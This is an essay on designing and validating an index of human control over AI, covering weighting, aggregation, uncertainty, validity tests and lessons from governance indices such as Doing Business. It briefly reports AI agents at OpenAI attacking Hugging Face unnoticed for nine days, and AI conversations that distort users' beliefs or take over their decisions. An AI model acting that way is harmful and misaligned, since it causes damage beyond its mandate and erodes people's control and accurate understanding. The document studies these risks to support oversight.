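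The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which imply that all the components are worth the same. Weighting every indicator equally can also weight the components unequally. If oversight has eight indicators and exit has two, a simple average of all ten gives oversight four times the weight of exit. Designers can prevent this by averaging within each component first.

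The weights in a weighted mean determine how large a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another, though people often think of them as measures of importance. If oversight has a weight of 0.4 and exit has 0.1, a rise of 0.1 in oversight makes up for a fall of 0.4 in exit. Experts who would say that oversight is four times as important as exit might hesitate to accept that trade, so designers should ask them about it directly.

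Factor analysis can produce weights from the data, but they reflect which components move together, not which matter most. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each unit the weights that maximize its score. This can be fair to countries with different priorities, but it would let AI developers hide their weaknesses. Without limits on the weights, the method could put all of A's weight on oversight and give it a score of 0.9, despite its 0.1 on reversibility.

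A third method is to give each expert a budget of, say, 100 points to divide among the components. The OECD considers this suitable for up to 10 or 12 items, because the task becomes too taxing with more. It would work well for three or four components of human control. The panel should include people affected by AI decisions as well as engineers and regulators, and it should set the weights before anyone sees the scores. If the groups disagree strongly, the index can include totals under each group's weights.

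The aggregation rule also affects how much the weights matter. If the other components share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A under the arithmetic mean only when reversibility gets more than about 45% of the weight. Under the geometric mean, the switch happens at about 24%, which is almost exactly reversibility's share under equal weights. A panel's choice between 20% and 30% for reversibility would therefore decide the ranking under the geometric mean but not under the arithmetic mean.

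### One number or a dashboard

International IDEA avoids some of these problems by publishing no overall score. It scores 174 countries separately on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and on narrower subjects within them. Skaaning and Hudson argue that countries can organise democracy in different ways, and that users learn more from separate scores than from a "mash-up".

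Two countries can have similar totals but very different component scores. In an example from the OECD's handbook, Finland scored 74 and Japan 70 on the Technology Achievement Index. Finland scored 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. A minister in either country would learn far more from the separate scores than from the total.

The main argument for a single number is that people will use it. The OECD agrees that composites are much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators, but warns that users "easily and often" misinterpret composites. A dashboard for 360 decision domains would have 1,440 component scores, and hardly anyone would read them all. If the index has no total, a journalist can calculate one, most likely by taking the mean, which penalizes a serious weakness less than any other rule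 compared here.

International IDEA combines 155 indicators into four main scores but doesn't combine those into a single total, which is the hardest step to justify. An AI index should also leave out a total at first. Until a pilot shows how the components relate to one another, nobody can say how much a total would depend on the formula used to calculate it.

The dashboard could show each component's score, its margin of uncertainty and its change since the previous year. The headline figure could be the number of high-stakes domains in which at least one core component is probably below 0.4. A statement such as "people lack an essential part of control in 9 of 40 high-stakes domains" is as easy to quote as a score, and it doesn't let strength in one area offset weakness in another. The 0.4 threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, so the index should also publish the counts for 0.3 and 0.5.

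If the designers decide to publish a total, the geometric mean of oversight, reversibility and exit is probably the best choice. It penalises imbalance, and it doesn't shrink when the number of components changes. The lowest of the three scores should always appear next to the total. The geometric mean is a compromise for high-stakes domains because it still lets a very high score partly offset a low one.

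### Carrying uncertainty into the total

A total needs its own margin of uncertainty, which designers can't calculate from the components' best estimates alone. Coppedge and colleagues randomly draw 900 of the model's simulated scores for each component, apply the formula 900 times, and report the median and a 68% interval of the resulting totals. Components that come straight from facts, such as the share of adults who can vote, have the same value each time.

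The same procedure gives the probability that one domain outranks another. In the next table, every component of A and B has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Rule | Chance that A scores higher than B |
|---|---|
| Mean | Over 99% |
| Half mean, half product | About 99% |
| Product or geometric mean | Just over 40% |
| Minimum | Under 1% |

An index could truthfully report near-certainty that A was ahead if it used the mean, or that A was behind if it used the minimum. The margin of uncertainty covers errors in the ratings but not doubt about which rule to use. The geometric mean doesn't clearly put either domain ahead, largely because it is so sensitive to A's low reversibility score. If that score were 0.05 instead of 0.10, A's total would fall from 0.49 to 0.41, and if it were 0.15, the total would rise to 0.54.

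It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent. Picking values at random from each component treats a mistake about oversight as unrelated to a mistake about exit. In a small index, the same 15 coders may rate all the components, and a panel that is too trusting about one will probably be too trusting about the others. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out in a mean. The designers should therefore resample coders, keeping each coder's ratings together, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and recalculate every component from each new panel before calculating the total. This preserves any correlation between a coder's errors on different components, but it can't detect an error that all the coders share.

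The designers can then test how much the ranking depends on their other choices. The OECD recommends recalculating a composite many times while leaving out individual indicators, changing the weights, rescaling the data differently, filling in missing data by other methods and switching the aggregation rule. For an index of 12 AI developers, the designers could do 1,000 runs, each time resampling the coders, dropping one indicator at random and varying each component's weight within the range the expert panel considered reasonable. They would then report, for example, that a developer ranked between third and seventh in 90% of the runs, rather than only that it ranked fifth.

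The team can also find the source of the instability by holding one choice fixed at a time, repeating the runs and measuring how much the spread of totals narrows. If fixing the weights narrows it by 5% and fixing the panel of coders narrows it by 60%, the team should hire more coders rather than keep debating the weights.

The designers should treat the aggregation rule separately from the other sources of uncertainty, although the OECD lists them together. Switching from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean changes what the score measures. If the designers have decided that attentive reviewers can't make up for a system nobody can withdraw, they should leave runs that use the arithmetic mean out of the range of plausible ranks. They should publish those results in a separate column, so that readers who disagree about the concept can see what difference the rule makes.

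## Testing whether the index measures human control

An index with careful coders, a suitable statistical model and a sensible aggregation rule can still measure the wrong thing. Its scores might mostly reflect how much an organisation uses AI, or how much bad news the coders have read about that organisation. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after, which here is human control under the narrow definition.

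Researchers commonly test four aspects of an index's validity. Content validity is whether the questions cover the whole concept. Convergent validity is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity is whether it differs from measures of other concepts. Predictive validity is whether the score forecasts the events it should. Each test is useful only if the designers say in advance what result the index needs to pass, and accept that it might fail.

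### Do the questions cover human control?

V-Dem's yearly check for estimates that look wrong works fairly well for democracy, because a historian would notice if Germany's score rose in 1933. Nobody knows as much about how well a hospital or a developer actually controls AI, so a score that looks right may only match what people already believed.

A better check would be to have someone who has never seen the questionnaire collect 30 published incidents in which people failed to notice, stop or undo something an AI system did. Two readers would then independently decide which question, if any, should have revealed the weakness behind each incident beforehand. For example, a questionnaire with questions only about off switches would not cover the week in July 2026 when OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If several incidents of the same kind had no matching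 question, the index would fail this test of its content.

### Why agreement with other indices proves little

Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's electoral index has a correlation of .85 with Polity, a long-running dataset on how democratic governments are, and .90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights. Squaring these figures shows that the index shares about 72% of its variation with Polity and 81% with Freedom House's ratings. But Coppedge and colleagues think such comparisons are of limited use, because they have doubts about the other indices and only a few of those are similar enough to V-Dem's for a fair comparison.

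Indices can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the true differences in control between organisations have a variance of 1. Two indices both pick up these differences, but their coders read the same reports, which adds a shared bias that also has a variance of 1. Each index then has its own random error with a variance of 0.35. The correlation between the two indices would be 2 ÷ 2.35, or 0.85, the same as between V-Dem and Polity. The correlation of either index with actual control would be only 1 ÷ √2.35, or 0.65. (The real democracy indices may have much less bias in common, but a correlation of .85 can't rule it out.)

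The producer of a democracy indicator appears to affect its values. In *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, Elff and Ziaja (2018) applied confirmatory factor analysis to 23 indicators from V-Dem, Polity, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. This method can separate what indicators share because they describe the same thing from what they share because they come from the same source. Elff and Ziaja found strong evidence of source effects in all four sources. They also found that the sources agreed more easily on countries' long-term averages, and that source effects were strongest in yearly changes. This is discouraging for an index of human control, whose main purpose would be to detect changes.

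There is no established measure of human control over AI to compare the index with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a 0-to-1 figure for human influence, but only as conceptual shorthand, and the figure doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

Mathematical measures of power are more precise, though so far they suit small, well-defined settings. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. It measures how much you learn about the result from knowing what the person did. If an AI system awarded a claimant her benefit regardless of what she did, her empowerment would be zero, but a measure of which outcomes are still possible would show no loss because she still gets the money.

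*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out conditions that a measure of power should meet when an AI system can only give advice. The measure should track people's ability to steer events, not their luck. The AI's measured power should be zero if its messages have no effect. If the person always obeys, it should equal the power the AI would have if it acted directly.

A good test for coders, based on the last condition, is to have them rate two invented offices, one where an AI system decides every claim alone and one where staff approve whatever the system recommends, even when it is plainly wrong. The two offices should get nearly the same rating for oversight. If the second scores much higher, coders are giving credit just for having a person present.

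Researchers could also build a simulated office, calculate how much its staff's actions affect the results (a measure called empowerment), and see whether coders' ratings rise with it. The match should not be perfect, because a person facing 100 unlabelled switches that all do different things has a lot of empowerment but can't use it to get what she wants.

### Separating control from adoption

Discriminant validity is the hardest test for this index. Organisations that use a lot of AI may well have less control over it, so a crude measure of adoption could be mistaken for a measure of control for years.

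In software, the share of work done by AI doesn't determine how much control people have. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, but even if it is right, human control could have risen or fallen. An engineer who decides what to build, tests the result and can reverse a bad change may have more influence over the product than when she typed every line. She has less if nobody on her team can follow the code any longer and they approve changes on trust. Both situations are possible whether Claude writes 80% of the code or all of it.

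To tell the two teams apart, a coder would need to know how often reviewers reject Claude's changes and whether the team could repair a serious fault with Claude switched off. If an index gave both teams the same score because they used the same amount of AI, it would be measuring adoption rather than control.

Some correlation between the index and AI adoption is legitimate, because adoption can cause a loss of control, as it did at the licensing office that cut its staff. The designers should therefore ask how much information the score adds beyond an organisation's adoption of AI, the capability of its systems and the regulations it must follow, rather than require a correlation of zero.

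Suppose two separate panels of coders rate the same domains and their scores correlate at 0.8. About 80% of the variation in each panel's scores is then consistent, and the rest is noise. If adoption, capability and regulation together explain 75% of the variation, only about 5% is left for human control to explain. If they explain 30%, the coders are also responding to something else. That could still be an organisation's reputation, so this result would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the index measures human control.

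An experiment with invented cases would give clearer evidence. Coders could rate two hospitals, one where AI does 20% of the scheduling and one where it does 90%, with the same staff, records and ability to work without AI. The two ratings should hardly differ. In a second pair, AI's share of the work would stay the same but the staff's ability to work without it would change, and the ratings should differ a lot. With 60 coders, and a standard deviation of 1 point in the difference between each coder's two ratings, the margin of error for the average difference would be about ±0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4, small enough to detect even a modest bias against heavy users of AI.

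New regulations and model releases allow similar tests with real events. If scores for European hospitals jump when the EU's delayed duties for high-risk AI systems take effect in December 2027, before the hospitals have changed how they work, coders are rating the law rather than human control. Likewise, the release of a more capable model shouldn't lower the score of an organisation that hasn't installed it.

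People may also adopt AI because they feel it gives them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links how people use AI to the gains in agency they perceive. An index that treated all adoption as a loss of control would then contradict many users' experience. But a large study of conversations with Claude suggests that people's impressions aren't a reliable guide either.

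### What 1.5 million conversations can and can't show

*Who's in Charge?* comes closest so far to measuring disempowerment at scale. Its authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

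A small AI model first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

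| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over personal decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over decisions was the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level, so a headline based on one level could mislead. Signs of actual harm were rarer still. About 0.048% of conversations suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. According to the study, these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never tell the AI.

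To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the three types of potential and on four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every case except the severe ones. Because only one person rated the conversations, the study also couldn't show how often people agree with one another. A separate check found that the first model had wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one measure.

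The rates for severe cases are particularly uncertain because such cases are rare. If the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in that row. A check of 50 conversations couldn't detect such a rare error. The study warns against treating its results as precise estimates.

Its comparison between topics is more useful for an index of human control. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all the conversations, so a measure of adoption would have identified it as the main concern.

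Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. These ratings came from a different sample of people who chose to give feedback. An index that relied on users' satisfaction could therefore rise as their control fell.

The study can't show whether institutions are losing control. It looked at single conversations on a consumer service and didn't follow users over time. A caseworker's chat with Claude wouldn't show whether her agency could change suppliers or whether claimants win appeals, and a system that assesses claims automatically may produce no conversation at all. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that society could be gradually disempowered with or without the individual disempowerment it measured.

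The study also defines disempowerment differently from the index. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. In its example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. The same loss would matter in an index of human control if the GPS failed and the ship had no other way to find its position. A low correlation between the two measures therefore wouldn't count against the index.

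Conversation data could still help with narrower questions, such as how often reviewers ask an AI system to decide for them. Until recently, outsiders mostly had to rely on developers' own analyses or public datasets of more casual use. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data. More such access would let the index team test coders' opinions about workplace reliance without asking a developer to do the analysis.

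### Dashboards of AI influence

The index could also be compared with public dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment that collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods similar to time series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects occur, once researchers have a clearer concept of it.

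Such a dashboard can track AI's spread, but it doesn't measure human control. AI's influence can grow without any loss of control, as it does in the software team that understands and tests its code. News is also a poor comparison series, because the number of stories depends on what journalists find interesting.

The index team should therefore use dashboards mainly to test discriminant validity. If the index fell in proportion to every increase in AI influence shown on a dashboard, it would duplicate the dashboard at greater expense. The team should compare yearly changes rather than levels, because any two series that move steadily over five years will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

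Projections are even less useful. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes observable signs that institutions are losing capacity, but its model assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, so an index that matched the model's curve would only have matched its assumptions. The rate comes from research on organisational learning, including findings on the knowledge firms lose when they outsource work. At 8% a year, half the capacity would be gone in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, which would move the halfway point to between about 4 and 23 years. It also cites a skill loss of 10–15% a month among people who rely on AI, and even 10% a month would remove about 72% of the skill within a year.

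### Drills, appeals and incidents

The most convincing tests compare scores with what organisations can and can't do. The team should publish the scores before making the comparison, and keep the test results from coders until they have finished rating. If coders already know that a hospital failed a shutdown drill, a low score for that hospital doesn't show that the index measures control.

A known-group contrast is the easiest place to start. Researchers could find 12 pairs of organisations that use AI to a similar extent, where one in each pair has coped without its AI system for a week in the past two years and the other has tried and failed. Coders wouldn't know which organisation had coped. If their ratings were no better than coin tosses, the organisation that coped would score higher in at least ten of the 12 pairs only about 2% of the time. Matching on AI use is essential because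 otherwise coders could pass the test by giving heavy users low scores.

Timed drills are a stronger test. An outside team would order the organisation to stop using the AI system on a date the organisation didn't choose, time how long the system took to stop, and see whether staff could keep the service above its minimum standard for a week. The team would also have to check that nobody had quietly started using another chatbot. The week matches the earlier question on withdrawal, where a rating of 2 or more means the service could last at least that long without the system.

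Drills in hospitals and power grids would need safeguards. Organisers should end a drill early and count it as a failure if the service gets close to the minimum. For some systems, including most military ones, a simulation would be the only responsible choice. Organisations should be chosen by lottery rather than volunteer. Refusals should be public, though a refusal alone doesn't show that the organisation would have failed.

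Researchers can use appeals to test the separate contestability score, which should rise with the share of wrongful refusals that agencies correct. If it rose with their overturn rates instead, coders would be giving high scores to agencies like the one in the earlier example, which overturned 60% of the refusals that people appealed but corrected only 6% of its wrongful refusals.

The most important test of an early warning system is whether one year's scores predict how quickly organisations contain incidents the next year. Researchers should measure containment time from the start of the incident. Measuring from discovery would leave out the nine days before OpenAI found out about its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Organisations that never notice their incidents won't appear in the data, so researchers would need outside reports too. They would also have to wait for about 47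 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and for more if they allowed for differences in severity.

The index should also have to outperform a cheaper measure. For instance, researchers could divide the number of staff who can do the job manually by the daily caseload, and test how well this ratio predicts the drill results. If the ratio predicted them as well as thousands of expert ratings did, the ratings would be hard to justify for that component.

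The table gives possible predictions, with the most likely explanation if each one failed.

| Test | Prediction | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented office that approves everything | Oversight rating within 0.3 points of an office where AI decides alone | Coders give credit for having a person present |
| Invented hospitals with different AI use | Ratings differ by less than 0.3 points | Coders treat using AI as losing control |
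| Matched pairs | The stronger organisation scores higher on reversibility in at least 10 of 12 | Ratings reflect reputation or paperwork |
| One-week drill | At least 80% of services rated 2 or more last the week, and at most 30% of those rated lower | Coders can't judge who could manage without AI |
| Appeals | The top third of agencies corrects at least twice the share of wrongful refusals that the bottom third does | The contestability score reflects rules, not results |
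| Later incidents | Higher scores go with faster containment, even among organisations with similar AI use | The index gives no useful warning |

These thresholds are judgment calls, and the designers should publish theirs before the first round of coding. Failing one test wouldn't necessarily invalidate the whole index. If only the appeals test failed, they could rewrite the questions on contestability and keep the rest. A shift in coders' standards could also make the test on later incidents unreliable, even if each year's ranking were right.

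The most damaging result would be that scores stopped predicting drill results and incidents once researchers controlled for AI adoption. The designers should then stop calling it an index of human control and publish the adoption figures instead, which are much cheaper to collect.

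## How governance indices have failed, and what each failure asks of the design

An index is of little use if someone can change its scores before publication, even if those scores predict drill results and incidents. Designers of an index of human control can learn from how scores were changed at the World Bank.

### Pressure on the publisher

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The first edition, in 2003, covered 133 economies, and the last, in 2019, covered 190. The governments it ranked were also the Bank's shareholders, and some paid the Bank for advice.

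In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*, and the World Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

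In October 2017, the Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital and needed China's support. China had ranked 78th the year before and was about to drop to 85th. A manager had already approved the report for printing when aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. That would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have raised other countries too. A few managers then looked for answers that were open to reasonable doubt and would affect other countries as little as possible. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

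For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was by then a director at the Bank, wanted Jordan removed from the top of the list of most improved countries. The team checked Jordan's data, found it correct, and then altered Saudi Arabia's data so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan. Machen and colleagues also found that Djankov had ordered the team not to count some of Azerbaijan's reforms.

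Those involved dispute much of this. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to work on the 2018 edition, and Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. In October 2021, the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she then led, found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's ranking for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not find his denial credible. He defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms, saying he doubted they were real.

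The Bank ended the report on 16 September 2021. Its statement (World Bank (2021)) said that trust in its research was "vital".

Several features of the design had made interference easy. Senior officials saw the rankings before publication. Staff believed nobody could announce a new method and apply it in the same edition, but they could not find this rule in writing. They had nothing to cite when Djankov brought forward a new way of measuring the protection of minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He conceded that he might have been wrong not to tell governments first. Many employees also feared retaliation, especially those on short-term contracts, some of whom could have lost their right to stay in the United States. The team reported its concerns to senior managers only after Djankov had left.

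An index of human control should therefore have written rules, and nobody outside the scoring team, including the publisher's leaders, should see the scores before publication. When coding closes, the team could publish a digital fingerprint of the ratings file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Any later correction would need a dated reason and approval from two people, one from outside the organisation. These rules would not stop someone from pressuring coders before they finish, so staff also need secure contracts and an outside body they can complain to.

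The World Bank has adopted similar rules for Business Ready (B-READY), which replaced Doing Business. According to the Bank, the project has written protocols, a record of every change to its data, and public files from which anyone can reproduce the results. Governments can complete the questionnaires, but their answers do not count towards the score. If a government's answers contradict those of the private-sector experts, the team asks the experts to review theirs, but the experts can leave them unchanged. The Bank also publishes the schedule of its meetings with individual governments. These meetings may cover questions about the data but not changes to it.

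These are good rules, but the Bank still has the same shareholders. A government can also still influence the scores indirectly if experts tend to give way when it objects. The Bank could check for this by publishing how often experts revise their answers after a government's objection, and in which direction. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) relays a more basic complaint from critics, that B-READY is "label washing" that keeps its predecessor's bias towards the private sector. Secure data handling wouldn't resolve this complaint, which is about what the index counts as good.

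### Payment by the rated

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate the securities. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous, so a strict agency risked losing business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also contributed, because they badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

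Doing Business had a milder form of this problem. Countries did not pay for their rankings, but Saudi Arabia bought advice from the Bank, some of it on the subjects the report measured. Djankov had said in a speech there that the advice would bring large gains in the ranking. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like a "pay-to-play scheme". Even without corruption, the Bank had a reason to hope its clients would improve.

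Organisations should therefore not pay for their own ratings of human control or choose who produces them. The publisher also shouldn't sell advice on improving a score. Without those sales, the publisher would lose a source of income, and hospitals with little money might get less help than they need. Free public guidance would meet some of that need.

### Changing the rules to lift a rank

The Bank intended its rankings to change behaviour. A 2005 staff paper, which Djankov co-wrote, argued that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The following year, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted the kingdom in the top ten by 2010.

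Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *The Power of Ranking* that a government responds to this pressure because it knows investors, voters and other governments can see its rank too. Reforms accelerated after the Bank began to publicise the rankings, and governments set up official bodies to improve their positions. This is only a correlation, so Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with professional investors, in which information about a country's ranking changed the investors' view of opportunities there. In a case study of India, they describe an effort across several government departments to raise the country's rank. They conclude that states choose reforms "strategically" to improve their rank.

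If a government cuts the time it takes to register a company because it wants a better rank, new companies still benefit. It becomes gaming when the rule changes and the practice doesn't. Asia Times reports that countries often adopted symbolic legal reforms with little real effect. In 2015, the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the times that Doing Business gave for legal procedures with the times that firms reported in surveys, and found the official figures a poor guide to firms' experience. Weak enforcement could produce the same gap, so this doesn't prove that any particular government was gaming the ranking, but it does show that a government could have improved its rank without making life much easier for most firms.

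Narrow samples also let a country improve its rank without nationwide reform. China's score depended on Beijing and Shanghai, so reforms in those two cities alone could have raised its rank.

B-READY surveys firms as well as experts to measure how regulations work in practice. An index of human control could similarly survey caseworkers and nurses, not only the managers who write the procedures.

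The questions can also be gamed. Suppose a hospital learns that it will score better if it can run for a week without its AI system. It might hire temporary staff for the week of the annual drill and dismiss them afterwards, or it might train its permanent staff to schedule operations by hand, as the designers hoped. Holding the drill on a random date would distinguish the two responses better than any rewording of the question.

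### Ranks finer than the evidence

China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. A single defensible judgment about a law could therefore move a country past several others, and readers of the table had no way to know this.

Random error could distort a ranking of AI developers even more. Suppose 12 developers have the same level of control, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. If the errors are independent, the highest and lowest scores will still be about 0.65 points apart on average. Newspapers would report a best and a worst developer, and a different developer would probably rank first the next year.

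B-READY groups economies into fifths for each topic and for each of three broad areas, instead of giving them exact ranks or an overall score. This hides meaningless differences within a group but exaggerates them between neighboring groups. With 170 economies, each group has 34 members, so the economies in 34th and 35th place are in different groups even if their scores are almost identical.

It would be better to say that one developer has more control than another only when the probability that it does is at least, say, 90%. The results won't always form neat groups, because developer A may be clearly ahead of C while B, between them, is not clearly different from either. The index could show these comparisons in a grid, with the developers in alphabetical order.

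Fewer people would read a grid than a league table. Doshi and colleagues report that when China led an effort to remove the Doing Business rankings, the economist Steve Hanke objected that this would destroy the report's usefulness as a policy tool. He was probably right that a more complex format puts less pressure on governments. But a new index needs to avoid false alarms more than it needs publicity, because companies will use its first mistakes to discredit it.

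### Disputes over who is judging

Governments that do badly in democracy ratings often attack the raters. In March 2021, Freedom House lowered India's status from "free" to "partly free", and V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy. The Indian government called the Freedom House assessment misleading. The following year, economists who advised the prime minister complained that such indices depend on the opinions of a few unnamed experts.

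V-Dem can answer part of this complaint because it publishes its coders' ratings anonymously. Suppose five coders all rate a court's independence as 3 one year, and the average falls to 2.6 the next. If one coder has moved from 3 to 1 and the others haven't changed, the government can fairly argue that the fall reflects one person's opinion. If stricter coders have replaced two of the original five, an outsider can recalculate the result without the newcomers. But if the average had fallen to 2 because all five coders answered 2, the government couldn't blame a single hostile coder.

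Readers can't tell from the ratings whether all five coders shared a bias, or whether they were qualified to judge. A government that doubts the coders can't check who they are, because V-Dem protects their anonymity. An index of human control would face the same objection from companies with large legal and publicity departments. An independent auditor could confidentially check the coders' qualifications and interests, though a company may distrust the auditor too.

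Asking coders to record the fact behind each answer would help more. A company could then dispute whether its staff took nine days to notice an incident, instead of arguing about an anonymous coder's motives. Some facts might reveal the source, so the team would have to withhold those.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the nearest AI precedent for an index tracked over several editions. In it, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about the large, general-purpose AI models they build, such as the data they used for training. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well and still have poor control over its systems.

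| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | None requested | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

The method changed between each pair of editions, so the averages alone don't establish that companies became much more open and then much more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes progress as having deteriorated.

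In 2023, the researchers collected information that was already public. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports, which could include new disclosures, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This increased transparency and suggests that researchers compiling an index can improve companies' behaviour by asking them for information. However, the 2023 and 2024 scores came from different procedures.

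For 2025, the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. They made some criteria stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as saying that a language model could generate text. Stanford University (2025) therefore notes that the criteria had changed when it reports the fall in the average score.

The set of companies had changed too. Four of the 13 were new, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored them 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their inclusion accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The rest could reflect stricter criteria, the departure of other companies, less cooperation or less openness.

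Some of the fall in scores certainly came from less openness. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM and Writer improved under the new criteria. Harder questions probably don't explain all of a fall as large as Meta's, but nobody can tell from the totals how much they do explain. Scoring the returning companies on both the old and new indicators for one year would have separated the two effects, though it would have taken a good deal of extra work.

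Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%. Those that declined gave various reasons, including that they were too busy and that they didn't consider themselves AI developers. The researchers still scored six companies that submitted nothing, including Anthropic and xAI, using public information. They had help from an AI agent, which on average found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed something the researchers had found on eight. People still had to check its results, because some of what it found was irrelevant. (The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, an awkward choice for gathering evidence about Anthropic.)

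The index included companies that refused to take part, which is a sensible rule to copy. But companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure willingness to cooperate with the researchers.

All 13 companies could also respond to their initial scores. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points during this stage, almost a quarter of the final average, mostly because of the companies' responses. Many of these increases were probably justified, since researchers can easily miss a document. But a company has no reason to point out a mark it received by mistake, so the responses correct only the scores that are too low.

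### Funding, drafts and the right of reply

An index of human control would need a steady income from funders who don't mind what the results are. At a hypothetical $300 for each set of ratings, the 1,800 sets in the larger design would cost $540,000 a year, before any spending on staff, drills or audits. The publisher could accept no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, so that it could keep operating if a displeased funder left. This would require at least five funders and a lot of fundraising, and five foundations with the same views on AI might leave the publisher no more independent than a single funder would.

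A compulsory levy on AI developers would be more reliable. A regulator would collect the money and pass it on under a fixed formula, so no developer could withhold its share after a bad score. But the index also rates governments, through their armies and benefits agencies, and a minister could threaten to abolish the levy. The best arrangement is probably a mix of a levy and grants, each committed for five years, with the publisher's accounts made public.

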